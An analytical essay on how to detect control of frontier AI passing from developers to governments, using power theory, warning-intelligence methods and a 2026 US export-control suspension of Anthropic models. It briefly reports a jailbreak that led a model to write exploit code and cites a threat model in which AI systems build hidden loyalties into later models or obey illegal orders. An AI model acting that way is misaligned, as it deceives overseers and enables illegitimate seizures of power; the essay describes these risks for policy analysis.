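# Signposts that control of AI is passing from developers to states and militaries

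## What it means for control of AI to pass to a state

A handful of private companies, known as frontier developers, train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best known. The companies' executives decide what to build, when to sell it and which customers to turn away. Governments want more say in those decisions, partly because a model that writes good software can also find security flaws in a rival country's networks, and partly because armed forces and intelligence agencies have begun to use the models themselves. Control passes to a state (a national government with its agencies and armed forces) when there is a lasting shift of such decisions from the developer to the state, so that the state's choice prevails when the two disagree.

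Control of AI can pass to a state without the state buying anything. The developer can keep its shareholders, chief executive and brand while the government decides the questions it cares about. A government that owns a large block of shares may still decide very little.

### The decisions that can move

"Control of AI" is a loose term for a set of decision rights, each of which is the power to settle one question about an AI system. *Soft Nationalization* (Cheng and Katzke, 2024) lists thirteen groups of measures that the US government might use to gain influence over frontier AI developers, from routine reporting to a complete buyout. Most of the measures below come from that list. The last row concerns model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

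| Decision | What the developer settles today | How a state could take it over |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Which models to build, and with what abilities | Official approval before large training runs, or a ban on some research |
| Computing power | How to divide chips between research, new models and customers | A public body that allocates capacity |
| Release | When a model is ready for outsiders | A licence, as for new medicines |
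| Customers | Whom to serve | Official approval of contracts, as for arms exports |
| Uses | Which tasks to refuse | A state list of permitted and forbidden uses |
| Model weights | Who may keep a copy | State custody of the files, or state ownership of the intellectual property |

Each of these can pass to a state while the others remain with the developer. A government could forbid sales to certain foreign customers but let the company decide what to train next. An army could obtain a copy of the weights and run it on its own machines for any purpose, while the developer remains free to sell the same model to the public. Custody of the weights is unusual because a state that has a copy no longer needs the developer's cooperation to use that model, though it still needs somebody to build the next one.

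So the question "who controls this company's AI?" usually has no single answer. One has to ask about a particular decision.

### Who prevails, who gives way, and who decides the rest

Robert Dahl's 1957 paper *The Concept of Power* gives a definition that is still a common starting point: A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. By this definition, a policeman who makes drivers turn left when they would have gone straight has power over them, but a man on a street corner who "commands" drivers to keep to the right does not, because they would do so anyway.

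Dahl measured A's power over B as the probability that B does something when A acts, minus the probability that B does it when A does not. If a student has a 1% chance of reading a certain book over the holidays, and a 99% chance once the professor threatens to fail anyone who hasn't read it, the professor's power over that reading is 0.98. Suppose a ministry asks a developer to hold back a new model, and the developer has a 90% chance of agreeing. If the developer had an 85% chance of holding the model back anyway, to finish its own safety tests, the ministry's power is only 0.05.

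On Dahl's account, a full description of power also names its base (such as a budget or an export law), the means of using that base (often a threat), and its scope, the range of B's behaviour that responds. Scope matters most for AI, because each of the six decisions is a different scope. Dahl saw no valid way to combine power over different scopes into one number. For example, he could make ten students turn up for a Friday exam, and the New Haven police could get about half of the overstaying cars near his office moved, but he thought it was impossible to say who had more power. A score for "how nationalized" a developer is would have the same problem.

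Dahl's test is easiest to apply when the two sides openly disagree, and often they don't. Bachrach and Baratz (1963), in *Decisions and Nondecisions*, objected that researchers who watch only open decisions miss the issues that never come up for decision. Their example came from a study of a small American town, where school administrators had real grievances but kept them to themselves after considering who ran the town and how. The equivalent in AI would be a developer that quietly drops a planned limit on military use, before any official has mentioned it, because its executives expect to lose government contracts otherwise. To outsiders, the developer and the state would appear to agree.

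Sincere agreement between developers and a government can look the same as government control. Bachrach and Baratz imagined an armed sentry who orders a man in uniform to halt, and the man halts. If he feared the gun, the sentry had power over him, but if he was a soldier who believed in obeying sentries, the gun was irrelevant. Executives who sincerely want to help their country's defence are like the soldier. Compliance can also reflect which requests are made. A president who sends Congress only the bills it is likely to pass will see them all pass, but this is not evidence of power over Congress. Similarly, a government whose requests are always granted may be commanding the developers, or it may be asking only for what they are likely to accept.

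Open punishment is also an ambiguous sign of control. Bachrach and Baratz argue that using a sanction shows that the threat of it failed, as when President Truman dismissed General MacArthur in 1951 because he could not get him to comply. By that reasoning, a public fight between a state and a developer, such as the one in 2026 between the Pentagon and Anthropic over which military uses the company could refuse, is evidence that the developer still held the decision when the fight began. How other developers behave afterwards may be better evidence of whether control is passing to the state, since punishing one developer makes threats against the rest more believable.

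The political scientist David Baldwin argues in *The Faces of Power Revisited* that the objection does little damage to Dahl's definition. In his view, it applies to one of the six measures Dahl used in a later study of New Haven, a count of who got proposals adopted or blocked, and not to the 1957 concept. That seems right, because a developer that gives way in advance is still doing something it would not otherwise do. Dahl revised his definition in 1976 to centre on A's preferences, which made anticipated reactions easier to take into account. Anyone applying the concept still has to estimate what the developer would have done if left alone, and that is rarely on the public record.

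In *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, the economists Grossman and Hart (1986) start from the fact that no contract can cover everything. For example, a publisher might hire a printer for a fixed number of copies under a contract that doesn't mention a second print run. If the book sells well, the owner of the press decides whether to print more. Grossman and Hart call the rights that a contract spells out specific rights, and the rest residual rights of control. On their view, ownership is the possession of the residual rights.

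This matters more for AI than for printing because nobody can list in advance what next year's model will be able to do or what the military will want it for. Any agreement between a state and a developer therefore leaves many uses uncovered. If the model is good at something the contract does not mention, somebody has to decide whether the military may use it for that.

Grossman and Hart treat ownership and control as practically the same thing, which works well enough between two firms. But a state can control something it doesn't own. Their wording allows for this, since an owner keeps every right except those given away by agreement or taken by force, whether by a government or someone else. A state can take specific rights one at a time until the legal owner has very little left to decide. It can also claim the final say on unforeseen questions without owning any chips.

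### Regulation, soft nationalization and seizure

Under ordinary regulation, the state sets rules for a whole class of companies, and each company decides whatever the rules leave open. Airlines, for example, must obey safety rules but still choose their routes. Under outright seizure, the state takes the company or its assets, along with the residual rights. Cheng and Katzke gave the name "soft nationalization" to the wide range of cases in between, where a government gains increasing control through many partial measures, which can include buying some of a company's shares, without taking full ownership.

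Cheng and Katzke forecast that national security worries in the United States would grow as AI became more capable, and that the government would answer each worry with whatever combination of measures seemed sufficient, keeping total nationalization as a last resort. They thought it unlikely that Washington would gather all frontier research into a new Manhattan Project, a popular picture associated with the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner. They argued that some of the companies concerned were worth more than a trillion dollars and had integrated their AI research into the rest of their business, that a takeover would meet fierce legal and political resistance, and that officials would fear losing the American lead by removing competition. Grossman and Hart give a more general reason: managers who lose the residual rights over what they build have less reason to put effort into it.

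In one of Cheng and Katzke's hypothetical scenarios, American intelligence learns in 2029 of a Chinese breakthrough in autonomous drone swarms. The US government leaves the AI developers' shareholders in place, but it requires security clearances for key researchers, restricts the export of research, puts its own people on the developers' boards, makes the companies devote substantial resources to military work, and issues permits for the use of advanced chips.

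No sharp line separates soft nationalization from heavy regulation. The list includes reporting duties and government contracts, but most large industries have both and nobody considers them half nationalized. A government veto isn't enough either, since drug companies need approval for every new medicine. Soft nationalization seems to differ in that officials gain a say over several different decisions, at a few particular companies, for the state's own security purposes. The unclear boundary is one more reason to assess control decision by decision.

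The upper limit of state control is also unclear. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) examines the extreme case, a single government-run effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people in every cognitive area. Even that might not require the state to acquire the companies. The Defense Production Act, a 1950 US law, lets the president prioritise defence orders and allocate scarce materials. The government might be able to use it to take up so much computing power that nobody outside its project could train a frontier model, though lawyers dispute how far the act reaches.

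In the Guardian in August, Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, argued for outright nationalization on grounds of democratic values and the public good rather than military use. Because public ownership can serve quite different ends, Wu (2026), in *Scaling Sovereign Wealth*, asks which forms of it share out AI's profits and which strengthen public oversight.

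### Three steps and four triggers

*Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, a June 2026 article in the Cairo Review, describes the American version of this process in three stages. The first is visibility, in which developers report to the government, submit models for evaluation, and disclose incidents and large computing clusters. The second is conditional permission, in which the state gains access to training runs and a say over some releases, who may use risky capabilities, and whether weights may leave the developer's premises. The third is operational integration, in which developers run classified projects and depend on defence and intelligence contracts, while the government directs some of their capacity and gives them priority for chips and electricity. Seizure becomes a serious option only if the government is dissatisfied with the results of these measures, or after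 a crisis.

By Dahl's test, a state does not gain control of AI merely by seeing what developers do. President Biden's 2023 executive order, for example, required developers to share safety-test results but did not tell them what to build. Bachrach and Baratz would add that a developer may build differently once it knows who will read the results. Decision rights start to pass to the state when developers need its permission to proceed and it can attach conditions.

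The steps may not occur in this order. By the Cairo Review's own account, Anthropic had put its Claude models into classified government systems before the 2026 dispute, and as late as June 2026 the US government still had no settled procedure for deciding on releases. Parts of the third step therefore came before the second. The steps are more useful for classifying measures than for predicting when they will occur.

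The article also names four triggers that could push Washington towards the third step or past it:

- A model crosses a widely recognized threshold, for instance in hacking, biology or autonomous research, especially if its own developer calls general release unsafe.
- The government loses visibility, learning too late about a major training run or a jump in ability.
- The armed forces come to depend on frontier models and demand assured access and the right to override the developer.
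- A geopolitical shock occurs, such as a Chinese breakthrough or the discovery of a large offshore loophole in the controls on computing power.

These are reasons for a state to want control. None of them shows that it has it.

The Chinese government can already steer the country's AI developers through party channels, model registration rules, state purchasing and the allocation of computing power. It therefore has less need to seize them, and a seizure could drive away the engineers they depend on. For these reasons, the Cairo Review concludes that China is further from formally nationalizing its developers than many American analysts assume, but closer than the United States to directing them in practice. It also finds no evidence that Chinese developers are deeply involved in their country's military industry, whereas the Pentagon already uses American developers' models.

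### Four stages

The transfer of control can be divided into four broad stages. In the first, developers decide. The state may buy, inspect and advise, but it cannot overrule a developer that refuses. In the second, the state decides some matters, as when the US government made Anthropic withdraw models in June 2026. A temporary order is weak evidence of a lasting shift, but if the state can repeat it at will, the state now decides what is released.

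Later, the state or its military directs development. Officials choose what the developer trains and how computing power is allocated, and the company works much like an arms contractor, whoever owns it. Finally, the state also commands automated production, meaning factories and robots run by AI that turn designs into weapons, chips and more robots with few human workers. This last stage is treated separately because a government that directs only research still needs many people to build and operate things, and those people can refuse.

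The visibility step falls in the stage where developers decide, and conditional permission falls in the stage where the state decides some matters. Operational integration can fall in the same stage as conditional permission or in direction of development, depending on whether the developer can still refuse work. A company may be at different stages for different decisions, and states can give powers back.

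### Why it matters who decides

When control of a very capable AI system passes to a state, different people could misuse it. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes different routes to seizing power for company leaders, heads of state and military officials. A chief executive could have AI systems build hidden loyalties into the next generation of models, some of which might end up in military equipment. A head of state could openly push for military AI that obeys presidential orders even when they are illegal.

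Heads of state and company leaders are constrained by different people. Stead and Hobbs point out in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* that heads of state have always depended on generals, intelligence services and senior officials, while company leaders have depended on boards and fellow executives. Both kinds of leader could escape that dependence if loyal AI systems did those people's work.

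Forethought therefore recommends different safeguards for developers and governments. Developers should have audits for hidden loyalties and security that holds even against senior executives, it says, while governments should buy military AI from several suppliers and never let one person direct enough of it to stage a coup. Some of its proposals depend on developers and governments remaining separate. It proposes that developers write a ban on helping with coups into their contracts with governments, but this works only while a developer can still refuse a government. It also proposes that governments oversee developers, but this check is weaker once the overseeing officials answer to the same person as the officials running the project.

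## What makes an event a good signpost

Most of the decision rights described above can pass to a state without a public declaration, so outsiders have to infer a transfer from events they can see. A signpost is an event, defined in advance, that is more likely if control is passing to the state than if it is not. There is no long record of AI companies coming under state control to learn from, but intelligence analysts, military planners and economists have worked with similar signs for decades and written a good deal about what goes wrong.

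### Signs of war, failing plans and recessions

Around 1948, American intelligence agencies began to list the steps that the Soviet Union would probably take before starting a war, such as calling up reservists or moving ammunition forward. Cynthia Grabo's *A Handbook of Warning Intelligence* (1972), a once-secret manual from the US government's National Indications Center, has chapters on how to compile and use such lists. Grabo distinguished an indicator, which is a step that the adversary may take, from an indication, which is evidence that the adversary is taking it. For AI, an indicator would be the government requiring security clearances for a developer's senior researchers, and an indication would be a leaked memo telling them to apply.

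Even before a major war, a country might take only a small fraction of the steps on a full list, and intelligence services would observe fewer still. Grabo cautioned that ticking off items had never produced a warning by itself. Compiling the list may have been the most useful part, because it made analysts work out in detail how an adversary would prepare.

Military planners use signposts to find out when a plan is going out of date. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) describes a method that the research organization RAND developed for the US Army. Planners list the assumptions behind a plan, pick out the important ones that could fail within the period it covers, and look for events or thresholds that clearly indicate an assumption is becoming more or less vulnerable. In a later book with the same title, Dewar calls the assumptions that a plan rests on "load-bearing".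 For a foreign ministry that relies on an American model, one such assumption might be that the developer could refuse an order from Washington to cut off the ministry's access.

Dewar and colleagues want a signpost to be unambiguous and genuine, and they expect ambiguity to be the harder problem. One of their Army exercises imagined the United Nations replacing the United States as the world's policeman. A UN intervention in a conflict would be a genuine sign, because nobody would have reason to fake it. But they thought that even seven interventions in a row would not settle whether the UN had taken over the role. Planners have to judge how many are enough, after allowing for cases that point the other way. State control of AI raises the same difficulty, because it can grow through many small measures.

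Dewar and colleagues' most successful example comes from the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell, which was considering a multibillion-dollar platform at the Troll gas field. Shell assumed that gas prices would hold up, which depended partly on an informal European agreement to limit Soviet suppliers to 35% of the market. Its planners reasoned that a political opening in the Soviet Union could end the limit, and they named people who might lead one, including the politician Mikhail Gorbachev and the economist Abel Aganbegyan. In 1985 Gorbachev brought Aganbegyan to Moscow as chief economic adviser. This signpost was specific, public and early, but it is a single success recounted afterwards, and Dewar and colleagues concede that one plan cannot prove a planning method.

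Economists have a better numerical record. The Conference Board, a business research group, took over a set of indicators from the US government in the 1990s and explains them in its *Business Cycle Indicators Handbook* (2001). Leading indicators, such as housing permits and share prices, tend to turn before the economy does. Coincident indicators, such as employment and production, turn with it, and lagging indicators, such as the average length of unemployment, turn afterwards. Lagging indicators help to confirm that an earlier turn was real. Similarly, a lagging signpost of state control comes too late to warn anybody, but it can show that an ambiguous earlier event was part of a transfer.

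### Lead time

A signpost's lead time is the date of the transfer minus the date the signpost became visible. The signpost is leading if the result is positive and lagging if it is negative. Choosing the two dates is difficult.

China's entry into the Korean War in 1950 shows how much the choice matters. On 3 October, Chinese officials told the Indian ambassador that their forces would enter Korea if American and UN forces crossed the 38th parallel. The Americans first detected Chinese troops in Korea on about 26 October. On 15 November, the US committee responsible for such judgments gave a substantial warning of a major intervention, and on 26 November the Chinese launched their massive offensive. The threat came 54 days before the offensive, the detection of troops about 31 days before it, and the committee's warning 11 days before it. But the threat came at most 23 days before Chinese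 troops arrived in Korea, and the other two events gave no notice of their arrival.

A government that takes over a decision about AI could do so through a similar series of events. Suppose that a senior official threatens in March to control the release of new models, the government announces a scheme in April, the president signs an order in May, and officials first use the order in July to block a release that a developer wanted to go ahead with. The threat may be a bargaining move, and the announcement may come to nothing. The signed order creates a power, but a court may suspend it or officials may never use it. Only enforcement openly shows whose choice prevails when the government and a developer disagree. If the announcement is the signpost, its lead time is one month if the transfer is dated to the signing of the order, and three months if it is dated to the order's first use.

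July isn't obviously the right date either, because if every developer starts to comply on the day of the signature, control may have passed before any enforcement. One workable rule is to date a transfer from the first time a developer follows the state's choice over its own, and to count it only if the state still controls that decision a year later. The rule is crude, and nobody can confirm a lead time until long after the event, but different people could apply it and get roughly the same answer.

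Observers should fix such rules before events begin, because afterwards it is tempting to pick whichever dates make a favourite signpost look good. People who specify in advance what would change their minds also find it harder to explain such events away when they happen, according to *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, a chapter of Richards Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), which grew out of articles for CIA analysts. Agreeing on rules is harder than it may seem. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, an article on military planning, describes a meeting at which US officers all agreed that their plan should define "unambiguous warning", but each offered a definition that the others contested. After more than 90 minutes, the argument was getting worse.

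The economists who officially date American recessions take the opposite view and reject any simple formula, arguing that a single measure is sure to run into trouble just when it matters most. That seems right for recessions, where a respected committee has plenty of data and time to study it. With AI there are few cases, and many observers have a stake in the answer, so a crude rule that anyone can check is probably better.

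Lead time is measured from the date a signpost became visible, because indicators seem to give earlier warning in hindsight than they did at the time. Looking back, the Conference Board found that its leading index had peaked about eight months before a recession on average. But it usually takes more than six months, and sometimes years, to confirm a peak, so most of that lead was of little use at the time. A classified contract might likewise be a year old when a newspaper first reports it. Grabo advised analysts to file each report under the date the event occurred, which is the right method for reconstructing what led to what, but measuring lead time also requires the date of discovery.

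### How much an event should change an estimate

Evidence is diagnostic if it helps to decide between explanations. Heuer gives the example of a high temperature. A doctor can tell from it that a patient is ill, but can tell little about which illness the patient has. Much of the evidence people collect for a favourite explanation fits the alternatives equally well. For instance, a contract between a developer and the armed forces is consistent with the state taking control, but also with the state being an ordinary customer.

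Heuer's remedy is a table with the possible explanations across the top and the evidence down the side. The analyst works along each row, asking how well one item fits every explanation, before judging any explanation as a whole. One made-up example asks whether Iraq would retaliate for the American bombing of its intelligence headquarters in 1993. Saddam Hussein's public statement doesn't help the analyst decide, because he might say the same thing whether or not he planned to retaliate. More frequent radio broadcasts to Iraqi agents do help, because they are more likely if Iraq is planning to retaliate. The analyst can also fill each cell with the probability of seeing that evidence if that explanation is true.

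With only two explanations, transfer and no transfer, dividing one number by the other gives the likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = P(event if transfer) ÷ P(event if no transfer)

A ratio of 1 means the event is useless as evidence. The higher the ratio, the more strongly the event points to a transfer. The bottom number is easy to neglect, and Grabo drew attention to it by asking how often a military step had occurred in peacetime, including in crises that did not lead to war. She disliked the saying that all indicators are ambiguous. Some steps, such as full national mobilization or giving field commanders authority over nuclear weapons, almost never happen except in preparation for war.

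The ratio alone does not give the probability of a transfer. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, note the objection that Heuer's method does not account for how plausible each explanation was to begin with. Methods based on probability theory require an estimate of that initial plausibility, called the prior.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a state is taking over a certain decision. Signpost A appears in 40% of cases where a transfer is under way and in 25% of cases where it is not. Signpost B appears in 30% and 3% of those cases, respectively. Out of 1,000 such situations, 200 would be transfers and 800 would not.

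| What the observer finds | Number among 200 transfers | Number among 800 other cases | Likelihood ratio | Chance of a transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A appears | 80 | 200 | 1.6 | about 29% |
| B appears | 60 | 24 | 10 | about 71% |
| B does not appear | 140 | 776 | about 0.72 | about 15% |

The last column is the number of transfers in the row divided by all the cases in that row, so for A it is 80 out of 280. Multiplying odds gives the same answer. A 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4, and multiplying those odds by a ratio of 10 gives 10 to 4, or about 71%.

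B's appearance is a stronger warning than A's, although A appears in more of the transfers. Only 24 of B's 84 appearances are false alarms, compared with 200 of A's 280. But 140 of the 200 transfers happen without B. Somebody watching for B should therefore be alarmed if it appears and only slightly reassured if it doesn't.

B's strength depends heavily on the 3%, and small probabilities are hard to estimate from a handful of cases. If the true figure were 6%, the ratio would be 5, and B would raise 20% to about 56%. The result also depends on the prior. With the 3% figure, B would raise a prior of 2% to only about 17%. People with very different priors may still agree on the ratio, which is a good reason to state the two separately. For actual signposts of state control, any such figures are rough judgments, useful mainly for deciding whether a ratio is closer to 1 or to 10.

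### Several signposts with one cause

If A and B occurred independently, both in transfers and in other cases, one could multiply their ratios to get 16, and seeing both would raise the probability from 20% to 80%. But if B never happens without A, as when a government always signs a contract with a developer before sending officials to work inside it, then seeing both is no more informative than seeing B alone, and the probability rises only to 71%.

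The error grows with the number of signposts. Suppose criminals use a frontier model in a serious cyberattack, and within two weeks the government summons the developers' chief executives, asks for computing power and sends inspectors. If each event had a ratio of 5, multiplying them would give 125 and raise the estimated probability of a transfer from 20% to 97%. But if such an attack sets off all three whether or not a transfer is under way, they amount to one piece of evidence with a ratio of 5, and the estimate should rise only to about 56%. The ratio for each further signpost should measure how much likelier a transfer makes it, given the signposts that have already appeared.

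Grabo recommended keeping a chronology of every unusual event during a possible crisis. Critics objected that this links events merely because they happen at the same time. She allowed that the criticism can be fair, but said that once a crisis was over, more of the information had nearly always proved relevant than most people had thought. Both points can be right. Events that spring from one crisis are connected, so they do not count as separate evidence.

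The Conference Board takes a fall in its leading index more seriously when most of the ten components are falling than when one has collapsed. This makes sense because the components measure different things, from factory hours to share prices. Signposts about AI should likewise count for more when they come from different parts of government and business over several months than when they come from a burst of announcements in one week, and ten newspaper articles about the same leaked memo should count as one piece of evidence.

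### What secrecy does to the numbers

Governments often have the most reason to hide the steps that would reveal the most. In 1962 the Soviet Union sent thousands of troops and the equipment for entire missile regiments to Cuba. Western intelligence agencies noticed the movement only at sea and in Cuba, not inside the Soviet Union.

Before India tested nuclear weapons in 1998, US intelligence had reported no indication that a test was coming soon. Heuer objects that rejecting an explanation for lack of evidence confuses an unproven explanation with a disproved one. Before writing that there is no evidence of something, analysts should ask whether they could realistically expect to see evidence if it were true.

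Suppose the state conceals signpost B in two thirds of the transfers where it occurs, and never conceals it otherwise. The public then sees B in 10% of transfers and 3% of other cases. The ratio drops from 10 to about 3.3, so a sighting raises the estimate from 20% to only about 45%. If the public doesn't see B, the estimate falls only to 19%.

The value of a signpost depends on who is watching. A developer's employee, a legislator with access to classified briefings and a newspaper reader would each calculate it from different numbers. Dewar and colleagues recommend that planners name an organization to monitor each signpost and check that it can do so, because planners are often badly placed to monitor signposts themselves.

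Some signs may also be deliberately misleading. A government may exaggerate its control over developers to look strong at home, and a developer may play down that control to keep foreign customers. Heuer suggests recording how easily someone could conceal, manipulate or fake each item of evidence, and who would have an incentive to do so. An official's speech would be weak evidence by this test, and a developer's cancelled product would be stronger, because cancelling it costs the developer money.

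### Early signs and reliable signs

An old rule of thumb is that three consecutive monthly falls in the leading index mean a recession is coming. The Conference Board checked this rule against the years from 1959 to 1999, excluding periods already in recession, and found 13 such signals. Six came just before or at the start of a recession, one for each of the six recessions in that period. Three more came within the year before a recession, and the other four were false alarms.

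Waiting for a fourth month removes two of the false alarms, but the rule then catches only three of the six recessions. Another rule requires a steep fall over six months and falls in more than half of the components. It catches all six recessions, with one clear false alarm and two borderline ones, but its warning time varies from twelve months to none. Six recessions are a small sample, and anyone setting thresholds for AI will have even fewer cases to use.

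A false alarm can still be informative. The index also fell significantly in 1966, 1984 and 1995, and no recession followed, but growth weakened slightly and many economists concluded that the risk of recession really had increased. Similarly, if a government came close to taking over a decision about AI and then drew back, the signposts would still have reflected a real risk.

Lead times for the same kind of event can differ greatly. Intelligence agencies once sorted their indicators into long-range, intermediate and short-range groups, but later dropped the distinction from most lists because it misled people. Some of the Soviet units that invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968 had moved to the border in early May, whereas preparations to crush the Hungarian revolt of 1956 took a few days. The agencies also dropped some very early signs. A programme to build many new submarines may precede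 a war by years, but it is weak evidence of whether or when one will start. A law letting a state allocate computing power could be a similar sign, since it may go unused for decades.

Ikani (2025) argues in *Beyond the Binary* that warnings fall somewhere between full success and complete failure. A signpost that gives a week's notice, or correctly points to state control over releases but not over research, is therefore a partial success.

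### Questions to ask about each signpost

The same questions apply to every candidate, from a licence for new models to an automated arms factory.

- What exactly counts? The definition should name who does what, and what evidence would establish it. "Officials stop a release that the developer had scheduled, and a published order or court filing shows it" will do. "Closer government involvement" fits almost anything.
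- What resembles it? The look-alikes largely determine how often the event occurs without a transfer, which is the bottom half of the likelihood ratio.
- Who can see it, and when? If only people with clearances can, the public should draw almost no comfort from its absence.
- Can either side reverse it? An order can lapse after a month, but a developer may have no means of getting back a copy of the model weights from a military computer.
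- Does it come before or after control moves? The first blocked release may come after control over releases has moved but before control over training has.

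## Government control over which models are released

Outsiders can watch the release of a model more easily than most decisions about AI, because they can see whether the product appears on the planned day. The signpost is a government delaying, narrowing or reversing a release that the developer wanted. A published order is good evidence of this, as is a developer's statement that it had planned something else. A late launch alone is not enough, since releases run late for many ordinary reasons.

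Developers often let officials test a model before launch, but the developer still controls the release if it may go ahead whatever the results. Early access gives officials time to prepare, for instance by patching government networks before hackers can use the same model, but it need not change the launch.

General rules known in advance are harder to judge. A law that requires every powerful model to pass a published test limits developers' freedom somewhat, but they can work out whether a model meets the requirements, and officials cannot block one that does. If officials can refuse a model without having to give reasons, the decision to release it has passed to them.

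### Executive Order 14409

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking abilities. President Trump responded on 2 June with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under the order, the director of the NSA, the US military's code-breaking agency, uses classified tests to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The order also required officials to design a voluntary framework through which developers could find out whether a model qualifies, give the government access to it, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who get it early.

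The government has access to a model for up to 30 days before the developer gives it to other trusted partners. A developer that uses the whole period and then runs a trial with those partners would therefore launch the model publicly after more than 30 days. A draft from May had allowed up to 90 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), and some industry officials had pushed for 14.

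The section on frontier models also says that nothing in it authorizes a mandatory licence or other official permission for releasing a model. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, pointed out that a president could not have created such a requirement by order alone. It would have needed a basis in existing law, and the order named none. But the disclaimer covers only that section, and a later clause preserves the powers that other laws give to government departments. The Commerce Department already had the power to require licences for exports, and it used that power ten days later.

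### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners who defend computer networks.

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic and a supplier of its computing power, found a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) for Fable 5. Officials learned of it through Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, according to Reddie (2026) in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*. According to Anthropic's later account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the technique got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

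David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the jailbreak enabled a working cyber weapon. He said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow and that the flaws it had seen were minor and already known. It later tested older and weaker models, and all of them could write the same exploit code. Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter asking the government to back down, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*.

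Outsiders can see who prevailed without settling that argument. In both accounts, Anthropic wanted to keep Fable 5 available and the government wanted it changed or withdrawn. Dahl's test of power requires this kind of open disagreement, which is seldom available.

Anthropic received the Commerce Department's directive on 12 June. According to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that day, the directive covered any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. It complied, but called the order a misunderstanding and objected that a narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

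The government seems to have shut out some of its own agencies too, since agencies were among the users who regained access two weeks later. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards" were in place and dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for a list of named organizations and for the foreign employees of those organizations and of Anthropic. Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, came back first, presumably because officials could approve its few users by name. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes a 30 June letter in which Lutnick ended the requirement for both models. Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July.

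The model returned with a new filter that Anthropic had trained in cooperation with the government. The filter blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding. Anthropic also promised officials wider early access to models and their safeguards, prompt notice of serious jailbreaks, dedicated staff, and significant computing power for government testing and research. Some of these commitments were new, while others extended nearly two years of earlier cooperation.

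### How an export rule can stop a release

American export controls mainly cover goods, software and technical knowledge that cross borders. The government can use them to veto a model in four steps.

1. The Commerce Department sends a company an "is informed" letter, which tells it that it now needs a licence to export a particular item. The letter takes effect at once, and the department doesn't have to publish it or ask for comments first.
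2. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country.
3. A developer that serves millions of people online cannot tell which of them are foreign, so it can only be sure of obeying by cutting everybody off.
4. Officials can then lift the requirement for the customers they choose, once they are satisfied with the safeguards.

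The Commerce Department had sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. But the breadth of this one was unprecedented, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). It was also the first time the government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model, as the law professor Alan Rozenshtein notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026).

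The third step depends on whether the developer's systems verify nationality. A company that did this could have kept Fable 5 running for Americans, and the same letter would then have restricted who could buy the model without taking it off sale. The veto also weakens once a developer publishes a model's weights, because the developer can no longer withdraw them. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) addresses this problem.

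The law may not support the veto. People use Fable 5 over the internet, while its weights stay on the company's servers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it a considerable stretch to treat such use as a release of the model's technology. The Commerce Department has classed cloud computing as a service outside the export rules, and said in 2016 that merely potential access to a technology does not count as a release. One of the provisions cited in the June letter concerns military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, but the letter applied to foreigners of every nationality. In January 2026 the House of Representatives had passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests many lawmakers thought existing law did not cover it.

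Commerce could argue that access may still leak the technology, because a rival can put a huge number of questions to a model and train its own model on the replies, a practice called distillation. But people can also reverse-engineer ordinary software from the version that runs on their machines, and the deemed-export rule explicitly excludes that version. Rozenshtein suggests another argument, that some of a model's answers might themselves be controlled technology if they contain information needed to build hacking tools already on the export list. This argument is hard to apply to the June letter, which restricted the models and didn't mention particular answers.

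Anthropic withdrew the models within hours, before a court could have tested the veto's legal basis. A veto with doubtful legal backing can still work if complying is quicker and safer for the developer than fighting it.

### GPT-5.6 and the unnamed models

On 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that at the government's request the model was launching "in limited preview instead of the open access launch we were planning on". This meets the signpost's definition because the developer said what it had wanted to do and what it did instead. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) records that OpenAI also said it did not think such a process should become the long-term default.

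It is less clear how far officials picked the first users. RANE, a risk-analysis firm, says the federal government had vetted them, whereas OpenAI said only that it had told the government about their participation. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. The restriction had lasted 12 days, and no public order had imposed it.

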